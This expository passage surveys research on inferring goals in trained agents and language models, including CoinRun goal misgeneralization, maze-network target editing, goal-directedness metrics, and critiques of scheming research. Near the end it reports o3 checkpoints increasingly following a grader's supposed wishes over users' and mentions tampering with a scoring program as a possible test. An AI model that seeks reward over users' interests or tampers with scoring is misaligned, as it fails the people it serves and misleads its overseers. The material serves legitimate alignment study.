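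The network's failures also fit the procedure that the researchers described. On winding levels with one long route, it succeeded up to 15 × 15 squares and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much time it had. This suggests that the signal fades as a route gets longer. In the 2025 study, the researchers traced the limit to the part of the procedure that extends routes. When they multiplied the weights for that part by 1.4, the network solved a level of 40 × 40 squares.

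The description is short because the same few operations build every route. This uniformity comes partly from the network's design, which applies the same weights at every square, but the network still had to learn what those weights should do, including how to extend a route and abandon a blocked one. The researchers found that 59 of its 96 channels, each a map of activations over the board, hold parts of routes. Erasing the memory of these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points, while erasing that of the other 37 lowered it by 10. The account is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels.

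## Evidence that a model has a goal

A network's behavior in training is often consistent with several goals, and with heuristics that involve no goal. For the Sokoban network, putting boxes on targets seems the natural goal to infer, since its training rewarded this and the routes it builds end at the target squares, but other explanations may also fit. Researchers have tried to tell such explanations apart with much the same methods that they use for rules.

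### The coin and the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. The goals "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore fitted the training equally well.

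The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often, so the success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The network's success rate doesn't show that it had partly learned to seek coins, because the difference of 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from its being better at staying alive.

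"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since each level ended in a wall that the network could have been seeking. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". The network's second output, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the two outputs tracked different things, neither of them the coin, although both were trained on the same reward.

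Whether a network misgeneralizes its goal depends largely on its training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to find coins elsewhere. Mazes required more variation in training. A network trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept using that location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

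Ordinary training maximises the average reward, and ignoring the coin lowers that average only slightly if levels with the coin away from the right-hand end are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the worst shortfall from the best possible result. It proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on average reward but not approximate training on the worst shortfall. In its experiments, methods that target the worst shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the solution that the proof covers.

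### A wrong goal or only a heuristic

"Move right" could describe a goal of being at the right-hand end or a heuristic of continually pressing the button for right. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James suggested telling such cases apart by whether something varies its path to reach the same end when an obstacle is in the way. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stay pressed against a card that blocks them, whereas Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs over it or finds another way round.

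The CoinRun network's jumps over obstacles don't show that it has a goal, because it practised them in training and each could be a separate heuristic. Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. This may not show that it lacks a goal, because every training level had ended at that point and the network had never learned what to do there. A better test would be a level where going right leads to a dead end and the only route to the finish starts to the left. A network with the goal of reaching the finish should turn back, and one that just moves right should stay at the dead end.

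The maze network comes closer to passing such a test. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the network usually went to the top right corner, where the cheese had been in training. These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the network often has to move left or down to reach the corner. A network that only moved up and right would get stuck in the first dead end. Reaching the same place by a different path in each new maze is some evidence that the network has a goal, though the new mazes are built like those in training.

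A third game gives evidence for heuristics. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A goal of owning keys could explain this. But the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. An agent with the goal of owning keys would gain nothing from those, while a tendency to move towards anything that looks like a key would produce this mistake.

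Consistent preferences might seem to be better evidence for a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross. Most of the agents learned to seek one object and then a second. The researchers gave each agent every possible choice between two of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and tried to summarise the choices with one score per object:

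probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The 276 pairwise preferences therefore compress quite well into 24 scores, although training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences.

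A collection of heuristics could produce the same consistency. Suppose a cross attracts the agent with a strength of 2, a ring with 1, and red adds 0.5 to either. Each object then has a fixed total, so choices between objects will fit the formula perfectly. Brown and Young found that agents responded to features, and to shape more than colour. They also found that a preference from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when it no longer helped. An agent's latest reward is therefore a poor predictor of what it will seek in a new setting.

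### Agents and devices

Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict what it does. He called this the *intentional stance*, and it fits his view that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the idea into a calculation. It describes a system either as a *device*, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. Thermostats are borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally short. For a falling stone, the laws of motion predict the curved path better than "it wants to reach the ground".

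If both descriptions are equally probable beforehand,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

This is the calculation used earlier to weigh test answers, with averaging added. P(behaviour | agent) is an average over all the goals the agent might have, and P(behaviour | device) is an average over all the devices. A description with many adjustable parts therefore gives the observed behaviour a low probability if few of its possible settings make that behaviour likely.

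The test used a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons, and the agent could make mistakes. A device reacted only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible devices, even without mistakes. The table shows how many bits each description needs for five paths.

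| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Almost 0% |
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 | Almost 100% |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 | Almost 100% |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 | 8% |

Each bit saved doubles the odds, so a saving of ten bits favours the agent description by about 1,000 to 1. The roundabout path still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the calculation allows an agent to switch goals. Otherwise, the agent description would need 133 bits and the device description would be shorter. Each random step takes about two bits under either description because there are four directions, so neither description saves any bits.

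A system can score highly without working out how to reach its goal. One of the researchers' own examples is the network in the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, which plays well without any search, simply by reacting to the board. They still count it as inviting the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A table with the best step for every square of the balloon grid would also count as an agent. Short descriptions of the lookup table List have the same problem, since they capture what it does but not how it does it.

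The result also depends on which devices are in the comparison. If they include every possible program, one of them is a general planner that finds a route to any given goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits to state the planner, so the difference between the two descriptions largely disappears over long paths. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that need a lot of computation, which weakens this effect.

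Langosco and colleagues used the same comparison to define goal misgeneralization. An agent must earn a low reward in the new setting, and the agent description must fit its behaviour better than the device description does. They tested the definition on four kinds of path. The agent description had a probability of 99.99% for paths to the goal's former location, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. These results are sensible, but the paths came from simple programs that the researchers had written. The researchers did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun network, where it would be very hard to do, so their results do not show that the network has a goal.

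### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out devices and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance. They represent the goal by a *utility function U*, which gives each outcome a number. For a single choice, they model the probability of action *a* in situation *s* as

*P*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *U*(*a*, *s*)) / sum of exp(β *U*) over all available actions.

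The number β says how reliably the agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it always chooses the best action. If there are *n* actions, then

goal-directedness = the average of ln *P*ᵦ(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*), using the β that makes it largest.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also predicts 80%, which requires β = ln 2. The score is

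0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. The scores add up over a series of choices, so a longer task can provide more evidence.

The same calculation shows how moving the coin distinguishes between two possible goals. Suppose an agent comes to many forks and goes right at 95% of them. If the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "go right" both score 0.49. If the coin is on the left at half of the forks, "go right" still scores 0.49, but "get the coin" scores 0.

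But the measure doesn't distinguish a goal from a reflex. A mouse that automatically turns towards the smell of cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that would dig a tunnel to reach it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative and the score depends only on how unlikely the result would be by accident. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour in the settings tested. They suggest that interventions could help identify true goals, which should still predict behaviour after the setting changes.

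The score also depends on what the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that never varies its behaviour counts as perfectly goal-directed, because its goal could be to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as the agent's position. In one experiment, they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four. The best possible behaviour then scored lower for that goal, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest square, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one it was rewarded for.

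### Goals and ability

These measures mix up what a system pursues with what it can do. A clumsy agent that does its best may score lower than a skilful one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

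In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of up to five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. Averaging sixteen measurements of a block reduces the error to about 2.5%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building. If random towers average 15 cm, towers built with careful measurement would average 17.5 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

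All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. No model reached the maximum score of 1 on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. On another task, which required building two towers of similar height despite disruptions, those two models scored very high even though neither did it perfectly. GPT-4o was excellent at building when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than the others on the whole task, so it scored lower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

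The researchers also tested persistence with a task in which a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except among the Gemini models, models with higher goal-directedness were more willing to rebuild. This task is closer to James's test than the others are, though starting again by the same method is easier than finding a new one. Some weaker models also got stuck repeating the same measurement, which someone who only counted measurements would mistake for persistence.

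A model can score low for reasons other than a weak goal. It may fail to work out how the parts of the task fit together, though the researchers checked its written reasoning and found that it nearly always did. It may also have learned in training to keep its answers short, which competes with careful measurement. The formula accounts only for the goal in the instructions. It also doesn't measure how the model pursues that goal, so a collection of heuristics that worked equally well on the parts and the whole would score 1.

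### Moving a target inside a network

If a network represents a goal internally, researchers should be able to change that goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze networks from the earlier experiments. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

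In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, a simple formula using three distances correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk. An agent that weighed the effort of getting the cheese would care about the walk, whereas a straight line through walls is more relevant to a heuristic that responds to nearby cheese.

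About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of activations, that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the 11 maps with those from another maze. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the location of the cheese.

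They then raised one of the 32,768 activations at that layer, at a position they chose. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Changing this one number altered its moves at many squares, in mazes with different walls. This is hard to explain if the network stores a separate response for each situation. It suggests that one representation of the target feeds a shared mechanism for reaching it, which would be a causal common factor in Davies's sense.

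The control was only partial. In mazes without cheese, the researchers measured the average probability, per step, that the network would follow the direct route to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A network with a probability of 0.7 at every step would complete a direct route of ten steps only about 3% of the time. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were the hardest to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese. The researchers found one adjustable target that competes with a pull towards the corner.

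### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a grid written out as text. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. Its success therefore doesn't depend on a heuristic like going down and right, but a more general heuristic of stepping towards the goal would pass these tests too.

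The model's performance in grids with walls is more informative. In a sample of grids without obstacles, every step the model took was optimal. In maze-like grids, where it often had to move away from the goal location first, only 66.6% of its steps were optimal. A heuristic of heading towards the goal location would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had the goal of getting there and was bad at finding routes. Everitt and colleagues tried to measure this distinction.

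Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the steps that were not optimal, 75% went towards the key. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs. The researchers suspect that it associates keys with progress in games. It seems to have pursued the goal in its instructions, while an irrelevant heuristic sometimes led it to take unnecessary steps.

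They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On grids where it identified 76%, a linear probe identified only 39%. The neural network probe located the model and the goal imprecisely, but on average it placed them less than two squares from their true positions. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the reconstructed grid was less accurate and the model's next move was easier to decode.

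If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes should make sense on that map. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. It's unclear how strong this evidence is, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, and even a random mistake will often look right once the goal has shifted slightly. Overall, the model's steps fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. The fit to the decoded grid improved when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, but this would count more steps as right whatever the model was doing.

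Probes alone can't show that the model uses this map, so Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from runs with the goal or the model in another place. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Patching at the grid text amounts to showing the model a different grid, and patching just before the move may simply transfer the other run's move. It therefore remains unclear whether the decoded map affects the model's behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge.

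### The grader and the user

Training a language model with rewards creates an ambiguity like the one in CoinRun. A grader scores each answer, and the answers that score well are mostly the ones that help the user, so the model could learn either to help users or to get high scores. To distinguish these goals, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose the behavior the grader was said to reward.

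The contrast is useful because the researchers can choose what the grader and the user each want. Suppose they teach one copy of a model that the grader prefers short answers and the user prefers long ones, and teach another copy the reverse. A fixed heuristic like "keep it short" would give the same answer in both copies. If both copies follow the grader's supposed wishes, their behaviour must depend on what they have learned about the grader. This test is close to an interchange intervention, except that it changes what the model has learned about the world, and the researchers don't need to know where the model stores that information.

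The shift towards the grader's wishes between stages of one training run is good evidence that this training increased their influence on the model's behaviour. If the later version were only better at acting on what it had learned, it would respond more to users' wishes as well, so that improvement would not by itself explain the shift.

It is weaker evidence that the model has reward as its goal. "When the grader and the user disagree, do what the grader wants" is a compact rule, and a model could follow it without seeking reward in any other way. To apply James's test, researchers would have to block the usual route to a high score and see whether the model finds another, such as tampering with the scoring program. If a model found varied and unfamiliar routes, its behavior would be much harder to describe without mentioning the score.

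### Whether anyone can measure a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that none of these methods can measure goals objectively. Its first example is the mouse, which may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and may or may not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. For any goal we propose, we can add another condition and get a slightly different goal that fits the same behaviour.

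This resembles the quus problem, but an experiment can still exclude any rival goal that predicts different behaviour, as the permeable wall experiment excluded "move to the wall". The difference between goals that always lead to the same behaviour matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the system will do. The two sides are also closer than the title of the critique suggests. Orseau and colleagues already call their probability subjective, MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may be useful.

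Another of their objections concerns systems that respond to each other. A mouse that walks away from the cheese while a second mouse is watching may be uninterested or bluffing. Deciding which requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. The objection applies to the formal measures described above, which treat everything around the agent as a fixed environment, and none of the experiments included a second agent with goals of its own.

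Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either. Different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". To show how hard it is to find goals in weights, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks. They then trained probes to predict from the weights which task each network had learned, but the probes did no better than guessing.

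That experiment supports much less than they conclude. They admit that the probes may be responsible for the failure. Someone could probably have identified the tasks by running each network on a few examples, so the weights did contain the difference in some form. Researchers also found a representation of the target inside the maze network and moved it, which contradicts any general claim that goals leave no usable trace inside a system. But the point about yellow things still holds. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether lines or yellow things were the goal.

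The limits on inferring rewards from behaviour are better established. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. The same behaviour can fit many rewards, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and if every outcome earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal. We also have to assume how well the system pursues its reward, since an agent that always goes right may be good at seeking the right-hand end or bad at seeking the left. Arghal and colleagues cite work by Skalse and Abate on what happens when this assumption is wrong, and proofs by Bellot and colleagues that a gap between the real world and the system's model of it strictly limits what an observer can infer about the system's goals.

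Experiments can remove some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can, in principle, identify a system's goal by choosing which environments to place it in and watching how it acts. But their proof assumes that the system has all the relevant information, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Arghal and colleagues note that language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

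In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical objection. They argue that research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, has the same weaknesses as attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. These are a reliance on striking anecdotes, a readiness to attribute human traits, and too little theory about what would count as evidence. In a famous example, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a name for the swan, or she might have named the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, came to doubt his own results when he studied the video recordings and saw that many of Nim's signs repeated what a teacher had just signed.

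The criticism applies to any claim based on a few transcripts in which a model appears to plot. It applies less to experiments with a control that shows what would happen without the goal. As controls, Armstrong and colleagues used a program that ignored coins, and Mini and colleagues copied activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place.
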